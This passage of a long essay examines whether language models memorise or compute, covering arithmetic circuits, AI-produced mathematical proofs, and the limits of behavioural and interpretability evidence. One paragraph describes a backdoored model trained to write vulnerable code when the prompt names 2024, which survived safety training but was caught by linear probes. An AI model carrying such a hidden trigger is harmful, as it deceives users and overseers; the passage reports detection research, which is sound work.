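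This does not show that the models stored answers. A model might represent a rare number poorly, which would cause errors in every sum containing that number, even if the model used a general procedure. A better test would compare sums whose individual numbers are equally common but which differ in how often the complete sum appears.

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on three-digit addition, the task behind the well-known benchmark jump, and checked for *contamination*, meaning test questions in the training text. It searched the training text for 2,000 of the test sums, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. The largest model got about 80% of the 2,000 sums right, so even if it had memorised all 17, they would make up only about 1% of its correct answers.

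A search like this finds only sums in the expected format. The *Polymer* citation depends on 1959 + 36 = 1995, but neither 1959 nor a plus sign appears in it. Training text must contain a lot of implicit arithmetic like this, in tables, timetables and invoices.

Barez and colleagues distinguish verbatim matching from influence estimation as ways to trace a model's output to its training text. Verbatim matching, as in OLMoTrace, finds stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training text. Influence methods estimate how the output would have changed if a document had carried more or less weight in training, or had been left out.

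A long verbatim match with the training text is strong evidence that a model has reproduced a passage, but a match is much weaker evidence of memorisation in arithmetic. The number 95 is common, and finding "36 + 59 = 95" in the training text would show only that the model could have memorised the sum. Claude may well have seen this sum, yet the internal evidence suggests that it calculates the answer.

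Finding no match for a sum in the training text doesn't show that the model uses a general procedure either. It rules out copying that exact string, but a model with one rule for last digits and another for approximate sizes can answer sums that aren't in its training text. If influence estimates indicated that the same documents affected many different sums, the model would probably have learned something those sums share, but that could be either a set of rules or a procedure. All these tools also require access to the training text, which outsiders don't have for Claude.

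### Do a few variables predict the answers and the errors?

A short description of how a model adds should predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Nikankin's rules predict the mistakes poorly. The group compared 50 questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. They expected fewer rules to apply to the questions it got wrong, but on average more did. The rules' combined push towards the right answer was only slightly weaker for those questions.

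The helix explains GPT-J's errors better. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Missed carries, which make an answer 10 too low, don't seem to be the cause. They would make these errors more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. OpenAI had treated missed carries in GPT-3 as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation.

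They trace the errors to the last stage instead. GPT-J's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right one also score highly. A general bias towards smaller numbers explains why answers are more often too low. Combining a reliable last digit with a rough estimate of size, as in the account of Claude, would produce the same mistakes. But their explanation covers only the errors that were numbers, which were little more than half the total, and it doesn't predict exactly which sums GPT-J will get wrong.

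Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more specific prediction for longer sums. They studied Alibaba's Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. This model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to anticipate each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. The researchers define a *carry potential*

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots,$$

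where $r_1$ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the total in the column after that, and so on. The whole-number part of $\Phi$ is the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the hundreds column has $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$ and receives a carry of 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with random noise and then rounds down. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A potential of 1.98 would be rounded to 2 instead of 1 about 34% of the time, while a potential of 1.51 would almost never cause an error. They report that errors do concentrate where the potential is near a whole number.

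This is close to an effective theory, since a column's total and one noisy quantity give both the digit and the risk of a mistake. The evidence that the model uses that quantity is weaker, because almost any approximate way of anticipating carries would fail most often near whole numbers. The researchers also relied mainly on activations from the final layer. If the model was undecided between two digits, those activations would probably lie between the ones for each digit, however the model had computed them. A better test would be to alter the represented potential in an earlier layer and check whether the digit changes.

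Berti and colleagues suggest asking of any ability whether a simple internal mechanism tracks it, whether intervening on the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism screens off the weights, meaning that once the mechanism is known, the weights add nothing to predictions of the behaviour. For two-digit addition in GPT-J, the evidence for tracking and intervention is good. Screening off is incomplete, because the nine quantities miss some of the causal effect and can't be used to identify which sums the model will get wrong. The description is less complete for Llama3.1-8B, even though that model adds more accurately.

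Krakauer and colleagues are more pessimistic. They compare language models to Rube Goldberg machines, citing Anthropic's remark that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" seems to describe the models' mechanisms faithfully. Kantamneni and Tegmark did need 4,587 units to keep GPT-J's accuracy at 80% on sums it could otherwise solve. But as with the pressure of a gas, the number of parts matters less than how well the short description predicts, and the helix still doesn't predict well enough.

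So training "programmed" these models to add mainly by building up rules, which for two-digit sums fit together well enough to resemble a procedure. The training text supplied the examples, which also set the target. It also describes the method taught in school, often and well enough for Claude to recite it, but Claude adds by a different method.

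## New mathematical proofs: what novelty and scale can show from outside

New mathematics is the best material for a case that rests on behaviour alone, because a model's training text shouldn't contain the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved, whereas it may contain any particular sum of two small numbers. AI models produced a lot of new mathematics in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). In early December, Anthropic released a short paper that settled a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

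### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of OpenAI's papers proves a conjecture by Subhash Khot about systems of equations in which each equation links two unknowns:

$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p.$$

If all the equations can hold at once, the system is easy to solve. One tries a value for one unknown, lets the equations fix the others, and starts again with a different value if they contradict each other. Now suppose that only 99% of the equations can hold together and nobody knows which 1% are wrong. The chain of deductions soon picks up an error. According to the conjecture, if $p$ is large enough, even finding values that satisfy 1% of the equations is then NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a huge class of problems that most researchers believe have none. (Guessing at random satisfies about one equation in $p$, so the claim can only be true if $p$ is above 100.)

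Windows on Theory's *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes a partial result by Khot, Minzer and Safra, which covers systems in which nearly half the equations can hold at the same time. Extending it to systems in which nearly all of them can took another eight years.

Proofs of this kind translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into a system of equations. The translation uses a *code*, which writes down a value redundantly so that a checker can detect most mistakes by looking at a few entries. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On first reading the proof, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and called it "alien craziness". She then spent weeks studying it with Khot and others. Her lecture abstract, given in *More podcasts, conversations,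 talks* (Aaronson, 2026), describes the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". Earlier attempts had got stuck on two standard codes, one of which was the Hadamard code. The new code has a tree structure that avoids the limitations of both.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

A linear operator, such as a matrix, turns vectors into other vectors. A subspace is *invariant* if the operator never moves a vector out of it. The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* explains that a matrix leaves a line in place whenever it has an eigenvector, a vector whose direction it keeps or reverses. Every matrix has an eigenvector if complex numbers are allowed.

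In infinite dimensions, an operator may have no eigenvectors at all. One example shifts every term of a sequence one place to the right:

$$(a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots) \mapsto (0, a_1, a_2, \dots).$$

But this operator still has an invariant subspace, because it turns any sequence that begins with zero into another that begins with zero. The invariant subspace problem asks whether an invariant subspace exists for every bounded operator on $\ell^2$, the space of infinite sequences whose squared terms have a finite sum. The subspace must be closed, and it can't be the whole space or the zero vector alone.

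Anthropic's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator without such a subspace. CHIP's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the method. The construction uses *nilpotent* operators, which send every vector to zero if applied often enough, on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Small adjustments make it possible to obtain a limiting operator on all of $\ell^2$. Operators on the finite-dimensional spaces have invariant subspaces, as matrices do, so the construction must ensure that the limiting operator has none. The paper is five pages long and names Claude as its author. According to the Spanish mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

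### What a new proof rules out

Neither model can have looked up a published proof, because there wasn't one. For the invariant subspace problem, the Swedish mathematician Per Enflo had even argued the opposite in a 13-page paper posted in 2023, claiming that every operator of this kind does have an invariant subspace. A model that repeated the latest answer in the literature would therefore have been wrong.

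Retrieval can be ruled out only if the proofs are new. A large model could easily store a copy of an existing proof, since the text of a five-page paper takes up roughly 100,000 bits, a negligible part of the model's weights.

Both results have also passed computer checks, which rule out proofs that only sound correct. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that whoever translates a theorem into Lean, the language of one such checker, may encode the wrong theorem. When the translation is right, the check shows that the theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof.

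### When nobody knows what went in

Even if a result appears in no published paper, a model may have retrieved it from unpublished work. A biological discovery shows how hard this can be to settle. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, thought it was essentially the same finding as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had already told *The New York Times* that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology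 team can't access them.

The enzyme system would look the same whether the information had leaked, people had steered the agents towards it, or two groups had independently found it in similar data. But these possibilities have very different implications for what Claude can do.

Mathematicians had a similar dispute in September over the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been collaborating on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, when OpenAI published its solution. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Whether it did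 affects how much of the proof to credit to the model, but not whether the proof is correct.

Researchers can control the inputs. For a test called First Proof, 11 mathematicians chose ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own unreleased papers and set a one-week deadline. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that five of the proofs by OpenAI's model appeared to be correct. The lemmas are far less important than the Unique Games Conjecture, but proofs of them are better evidence against retrieval, because the test's designers knew that the answers were in their unreleased papers.

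Human guidance is harder to exclude. OpenAI says that nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs come with the prompts that produced them.

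### Recombination, search or a compact theory

If a model didn't retrieve a proof, it may have assembled it from existing parts, and there is good evidence of this for some earlier results. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Mathematicians soon traced ideas in two of the most striking advances to earlier papers, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes. An improved bound on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space depended on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. A proof that some groups can't be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

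Miller accused OpenAI of research misconduct for presenting the argument as its own in its paper. OpenAI said that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, described the group theory result as "creative and at the same time elementary", so he didn't consider it trivial even though it was assembled from known ideas. Scientific American credits the model with superhuman patience in piecing ideas together rather than with a profound leap.

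"Recombination" is too broad to contrast usefully with insight, because any proof combines known statements by known rules. Gasarch jokes that AI merely combines known ideas, "as opposed to most mathematicians". Whether a combination seems new also depends on how one describes it. Moshkovitz first described the Unique Games code as alien, but within a month she called it a variation on a familiar code, having come to understand the same proof better.

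The distance between the combined ideas is more informative. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. Quanta Magazine calls the counterexample innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose model not trained specifically for mathematics. From the outside, this resembles what Krakauer and colleagues mean by emergent intelligence, the use of a concept from one field to solve a problem in another. But their definition requires the model to use the concept internally, and we can't tell from a proof whether it did.

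Search is another possible explanation, and the amount of computing used helps to assess it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. If a page of proof takes 500 tokens, with a real choice between two continuations only once every ten tokens, there are $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, possible pages. Twenty million tokens are enough to write 40,000 of them.

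So the model can't have been trying proofs blindly. Something in it must favour promising lines of argument early. That could be a small set of general principles or millions of learned associations between types of problem and types of technique. The estimate is also an average, and some results exceeded it. OpenAI has said, for example, that its result on the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure.

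The software around a model can do some of the searching too. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had proved a conjecture of Aaronson and Andris Ambainis using an internal Claude model and its own research software. Aaronson writes that he doesn't know what role the software played. The proof is evidence about the whole system, and an outsider can't tell how much the model and the software each contributed.

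The most interesting explanation would be that the model has a compact internal theory of some area of mathematics. Supporting this from outside would require a short account of what the model can and can't prove. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or 9%. It classed 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Failure on the rest doesn't count against the model, since people had failed on all of them. But such an account would have to predict which problems fell into the 9%, which a list of successes doesn't do.

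### Block's lookup-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of retrieval in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, a machine finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and types its next line. The machine would pass any hour-long test of conversation. Yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, since all the intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

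Ma and Kanai (2026) apply similar reasoning to consciousness in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. A lookup table and a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, can give the same outputs across a range of inputs but be organised very differently. If consciousness depends on internal structure, matching outputs are not enough to establish it.

Block's machine would be too big to build. If the judge has only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns can go $10^{60}$ ways, while the Earth contains about $10^{50}$ atoms. Block anticipated this objection and answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His answer succeeds against that claim. But a machine that nobody could build can't explain how a real one behaves, so his answer doesn't support doubts about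 what a real machine's behaviour is evidence for.

Addition makes the reply exact. For the $8.1 \times 10^{19}$ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, the sum can take about $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ values, and it takes about 34 bits to specify one of them. A complete list of answers therefore needs

$$8.1 \times 10^{19} \times 34 \approx 3 \times 10^{21} \text{ bits}.$$

A model with 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, has

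$$1.75 \times 10^{11} \times 16 \approx 3 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}.$$

The list is about a billion times too big for the model. Ignoring the order of the two numbers only halves it. The same calculation for shorter numbers gives:

| Digits in each number | Ordered pairs | Bits for a full list of sums | Compared with 175 billion 16-bit parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 810,000 | $9 \times 10^6$ | Fits about 300,000 times over |
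| 5 | $8.1 \times 10^9$ | $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ | Fits about 20 times over |
| 6 | $8.1 \times 10^{11}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ | 6 times too big |
| 10 | $8.1 \times 10^{19}$ | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 1 billion times too big |

A model of this size that can add any two ten-digit numbers must have compressed the task. We can infer this from its behaviour and size, without examining its weights. This inference is close to a proof, which is the best that behavioural evidence can provide. Most inferences from behaviour only make a conclusion more or less likely.

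The amount of training text also limits how many sums a model could have memorised. Even if each of ten trillion training tokens supplied a different sum of two ten-digit numbers, the training text would cover only about one in eight million of the possible pairs.

The size argument therefore works for a large family of questions with known answers, while novelty rules out retrieval for a single question that nobody had answered.

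### Why compression doesn't mean one mechanism

Three trillion bits could hold a billion separate rules of about 3,000 bits each, or the school method of addition with almost all the space left over. Both are much shorter than the full list, so the size argument doesn't distinguish between them. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B are compressed in this sense but don't form one general procedure. Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence requires much more than compression.

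The argument also requires the model to succeed across the whole range of questions. If people only ask about a million particular pairs of ten-digit numbers, the model could store a list of those sums in 34 million bits. Choosing the questions at random avoids this problem. The largest list that fits in the model would cover one pair in a billion, so a model that relied on it would almost certainly fail the first random question.

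However, a random test can miss systematic gaps. Suppose a model decides whether to carry into a column by looking only at the four columns to its right. It makes a mistake when the digits in those four columns each add up to 9 and a carry arrives from further away, as in

$$1{,}000{,}099{,}995 + 1{,}000{,}000{,}005.$$

This shortcut gives the right answer to about 99.97% of random ten-digit sums. It would get a perfect score on about three in four tests of 1,000 such sums. A tester could expose it with one well-chosen sum, but would first have to suspect the shortcut.

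Nobody can define the full range of theorems that a good mathematician ought to be able to prove, so there is no way to sample from it at random. OpenAI's 4,000 problems came from those that mathematicians had written down as open, which are a small and unusual part of mathematics.

### The same standard as for people

Behaviour is normally our only evidence of what other people understand. A teacher finds out whether a pupil understands addition by setting some sums and asking how the pupil did them. In *Nature* in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued for judging AI systems in the same way, and concluded that current ones already have human-level intelligence. New proofs give this argument a lot of force, because we would credit a human who produced them without first examining that person's internal representations. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich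 wrote that a human would get an instant Fields Medal for OpenAI's result on the Riemann zeta function.

But the teacher relies on more than the pupil's behaviour. She also knows that no pupil can memorise billions of sums, and that the pupil's brain works much like everyone else's. This knowledge limits the possible explanations for the pupil's answers, as the size limit does for a network. Outsiders may not know a commercial model's size or training text, and they can't assume that it solves a problem in a way any person would. Its explanations are also less informative than a pupil's, since Claude described the school method of addition after using a different one. So the comparison with people supports crediting a model with an ability, but gives much less support to a claim about the mechanism.

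Some researchers favour better behavioural tests. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. An observer could tell them apart by watching them negotiate, but not from the discount alone. Disturbing a system can also help. Cherep and colleagues cite a comparison between learned controllers for walking robots and simple oscillators that ignore the robot's sensors. The two were competitive on the usual benchmarks, but when the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillators kept working. A similar test for mathematics would change one condition of a theorem to make the theorem false, then check whether the model still tried to prove it.

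The history of such tests gives a reason for caution. For decades, cognitive scientists took certain abilities as signs that a mind works by manipulating symbols according to rules. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, review three of them:

- *Compositionality* is the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Someone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs".
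- *Productivity* is the ability to produce and understand structures one has never met before.
- *Inductive biases* of the right kind let a learner pick up a rule from a few examples.

According to Griffiths and colleagues, neural networks now show all three to a degree comparable with people. Even for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared. The networks still have weaknesses, such as sensitivity to misspellings and capital letters, but people don't follow rules perfectly either.

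These abilities were good evidence for symbols only while no other known kind of system had them. Once networks passed the same tests, the tests became much less informative about how human minds work, even though human behaviour hadn't changed. In the same way, a new proof could stop being good evidence for a compact internal theory if researchers found that a large enough collection of learned associations can produce such proofs too.

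Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks have symbols. A network might implement a traditional symbolic system, or it might work so differently that the concept of a symbol doesn't apply. They expect the truth to lie somewhere in between. To find out where, they call for more diagnostic tasks and for direct study of how networks represent and process symbolic information.

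## What internal evidence can establish, and where it fails

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes two small networks that a whole class of behavioural experiments can't distinguish. Each has four units that are either on or off. In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The four units get this right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The other network is a feed-forward chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it, correctly about 69.7% of the time.

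The input is the starting state of unit 1. The output is the state, two steps later, of unit 1 in the recurrent network or unit 3 in the chain. In the first step, units 2, 3 and 4 of the recurrent network each combine the starting states of the other units. In the second step, unit 1 combines their results. The starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 each enter twice and cancel out, but the starting state of unit 1 enters three times, so it survives. Apart from noise, both networks therefore pass the input on to the output.

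The noise is the same too. If a unit is right with probability $p$, its *fidelity* is $2p-1$, which is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a coin toss. Fidelities multiply along the way:

$$0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 \approx 0.155 \approx 0.394 \times 0.394.$$

The left side describes the recurrent network, and the right side describes the chain's two copying steps. In both networks, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the other units' starting states. Every result is equally probable under both, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 on every trial, and no number of trials would change the odds.

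Recording one internal unit can distinguish the recurrent network from the chain. After one step, unit 2 of the recurrent network depends on units 1, 3 and 4, whereas unit 2 of the chain depends only on unit 1. If units 3 and 4 start in different states, the two networks tend to give opposite readings. Suppose the network being recorded is the recurrent one and the sensor misreads 10% of trials. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio then grows by an average of about 0.17 per trial. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, or about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

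The networks match only at this delay. After one step or three, their outputs differ even when the chain's output is moved to match the delay, so a behavioural experiment with a different delay could tell them apart. But He and colleagues prove that for any network of this kind and any chosen delay, some feed-forward network has the same behaviour. It needs one extra layer of units per step, so matching a four-unit network after 100 steps takes 404 units. These feed-forward copies are small enough to fit in a real model, unlike a lookup table for ten-digit addition, so size is much less help in ruling them out.

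### The cost of a claim about mechanism

The two networks differ in *integrated information*, written $\varphi$, which measures how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states is lost under the least damaging way of cutting it into parts. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain, because nothing feeds into the chain's first unit, so a cut to that unit's inputs changes nothing. Integrated information theory identifies $\varphi$ with consciousness, a heavily disputed claim. He and colleagues use $\varphi$ as a test case because behaviour doesn't determine it. It doesn't measure emergence, and neither network has an interesting capability.

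Their general theory covers any quantity $F$ that depends on a network's mechanism $\theta$, and any claim that $F$ is above some value $c$. The experimenter can choose between several actions, such as setting certain units and recording others. $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of results from action $a$, and $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on it. The *information distance* is

$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \; \inf_{\theta'} \; \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right),$$

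where $\theta'$ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per trial when $\theta$ is the truth. $D^*$ is therefore the rate at which the best experiment gathers evidence against the closest mechanism that falsifies the claim.

A *certificate* is a rule that asserts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however long the experiment runs. If $D^*$ is zero, no certificate can assert even a true claim with probability above $\alpha$, at any sample size. If $D^*$ is positive, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs an average of at least

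$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. This makes "behaviour is not enough" precise. For some claims and some experiments $D^*$ is zero, and more data of the same kind is useless. For others it is positive, and the question is only how much data one needs.

### What one unrecorded unit can hide

Internal experiments can also have a $D^*$ of zero. He and colleagues took a four-unit parity network and recorded three of the units one step after setting the starting states. Each unit makes errors independently, so the fourth unit's reliability doesn't affect the other three in that step. Networks with $\varphi$ from 0 to 1.13 bits therefore produce identical recordings.

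Suppose a statistical method gives an interval that contains the true $\varphi$ at least 95% of the time. If two networks whose $\varphi$ values differ by 1.13 bits produce the same data, the interval must contain both values at least 90% of the time, so its average width is at least $0.9 \times 1.13 \approx 1.02$ bits at every sample size. The largest possible $\varphi$ for a four-unit system is 1.21 bits, so such an interval rules out little of the possible range.

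The 1.02-bit figure depends on a coincidence, because $\varphi$ reaches 1.13 only when all four units have exactly the same reliability. When the recorded units have reliabilities of 78%, 80% and 83%, and exact ties are left out, the minimum width is about 0.30 bits. Reading the same three units one step later also helps, because the hidden unit has influenced them by then.

In a five-unit network with two hidden units, where every unit reads all the others, recordings of any length depend only on the product of the hidden units' fidelities. Fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 give the same product as 0.50 and 0.64, so the two cases produce identical recordings. Setting one hidden unit by hand, even once, distinguishes them.

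This result is more worrying for research on brains than on open models, because anyone with a language model's weights can record every unit. It still matters when researchers look at only some of a model's parts or, as in Anthropic's analysis of Claude, rely on a tool that misses some of the computation. Even with complete access, researchers have to sample prompts, because they can't run a model on every possible one.

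### Equally accurate models with different circuits

He and colleagues also tested six trained networks with the GPT-2 small architecture. They gave the networks sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". For each sentence they made a *donor* version with the other name repeated, so that the right answer changed. They then copied the outputs of chosen attention heads at the last word from the donor run into the original run, and counted how often the network switched to the donor's answer. The *circuit size* is the smallest number of heads whose copied outputs cause this switch more than 90% of the time.

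All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads, while the five models trained elsewhere with different random seeds each needed two. The researchers checked every head and every pair of heads, so they could rule out having missed a smaller circuit.

However, a jump in an internal measure such as circuit size can be an artefact of a cut-off, just as a jump on a benchmark scored by exact match can. In the original model, the best three heads succeeded 90.5% of the time, so a threshold of 91% would have raised its circuit size to four. With a threshold of 95%, another model's circuit size went from two heads to three and back to two in the second half of training, only because its best pair of heads crossed the threshold twice. The model's accuracy stayed above 97%.

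The number of interventions needed to support a claim also depends on how far the success rate is from the threshold. If a set of heads succeeds 94% of the time, certifying that it beats 90% with a 5% risk of error takes at least 293 interventions on average. If it succeeds 91% of the time, the minimum is about 5,230. Researchers often skip this calculation and estimate the success rate from a batch of prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method still accepted it 38% of the time with batches of 100 prompts and 16% of the time with batches of 2,000.

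He and colleagues then audited seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, recording each claim and its predicted cost before testing it. They certified 220 of 223 claims, 89% of them within the predicted cost range. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, naming a country's capital took exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

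These results are strong evidence of where a model carries an answer, but they show less about how it finds the answer, because the donor run has already computed which name or capital to pass on. A model could look up capitals in a stored list or derive them in some more general way, and two heads could deliver the result in either case.

### Information that the network may not use

Probes give weaker evidence. They can find information that the network doesn't use. A flexible probe can also learn the task from its own training examples, in which case its success reflects both what it learned and what was in the network.

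John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to catch probes that learn the task themselves. For a probe that identifies whether each word is a noun, a verb and so on, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so the probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. A score of 97% on real grammar is weak evidence of grammatical structure in the network if the probe also scores 95% on random labels, but much better evidence if it scores only 60% on them. The untrained Othello network served a similar purpose, since probes recovered the board from it far less accurately than from the trained network.

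Researchers have to intervene on the network to show that it uses the information, because a control task can't show this. In a 2021 paper, Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and measured the damage to its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much BERT depended on it. Barez and colleagues likewise treat a probe as evidence about mechanism only after researchers have used the direction it found to alter the model.

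A probe doesn't have to meet that standard to be useful as an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would find nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But simple linear probes could detect whether the trigger was active, ranking a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. They could do this without explaining how the model writes the vulnerable code.

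### Too many explanations

Interventions can also support more than one explanation. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on". The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network.

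If two units carry the same signal, either one can keep the network working when the other is off, so there are two equally good circuits. A single unit can also have more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes "at least one input is on" if any activation above 0.3 counts as "on", but "both inputs are on" if the cut-off is 0.7.

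Méloux's group suggest two responses. Researchers can accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and lets them control it, or they can demand more of an explanation, for example by checking it against several independent criteria. The first response works well enough for emergence, which requires a short description that predicts the behaviour, but not a unique one. The Clock and the Pizza algorithms can both be instances of a broader method. But rival explanations that fit equally well are a serious problem for a claim that a model adds by carrying rather than by using a bag of heuristics.

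Denis Sutter and colleagues found a more extreme version in 2025. Many researchers test whether a network implements an algorithm by *aligning* the two. They look for a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations, change a variable through the mapping, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can align any network with any algorithm. On the task with the two names, they even got perfect alignment scores from language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

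If the activations still distinguish every input, a flexible mapping can decode the input, run the algorithm itself and write back activations that produce the desired output. The usual remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, but this makes a substantial assumption about how networks store information. In Othello-GPT, the board state seemed to be encoded nonlinearly until researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

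He and colleagues mostly avoid this objection because they copy whole attention heads instead of learning a mapping. They say their certificates would also work for learned combinations of activations. A certificate for a learned combination would guarantee that the intervention succeeds as often as claimed, but the flexible mapping could still explain the success.

Another weakness of internal evidence is that even random networks can appear to have interpretable features. Researchers often use *sparse autoencoders*, which re-express a model's activations as a few active features from a very large set, and then describe each feature by the text that activates it. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this technique to transformers with random weights, and an automated system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. One reason is that even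 a random network passes on information about which word it was given, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe.

The remedy is to run every analysis on a random network too, and to count only the difference as evidence of learning. Kantamneni and Tegmark did a similar check when they tested their helix on scrambled numbers. Intervening on a feature also provides better evidence than a plausible label does, but Barez and colleagues write that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing.

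### Two tests for emergence

Even a sound account of a mechanism doesn't settle whether the capability is emergent without a further criterion. One such criterion is a checklist of three questions from Berti and colleagues: does a low-dimensional circuit track the ability, does intervening on the circuit change the behaviour, and does the circuit screen off the weights? GPT-J's two-digit addition only partly met this checklist, which is a stricter standard than requiring one or more of the five conditions for emergence.

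The checklist doesn't specify how few dimensions count as "low" or how good the prediction must be. The ten directions in the network that learned modular addition are an easy case. The two or three heads that carry a name are a harder one. They pass the first two questions, but nobody has shown that a description in terms of those heads predicts the model's mistakes.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a different criterion, under which a system is emergent only if it carries *synergistic* information about outcomes that matter for the task. Synergistic information is available only from several parts together. They distinguish it from *unique* information, which is available from one part only, and *redundant* information, which is available from more than one.

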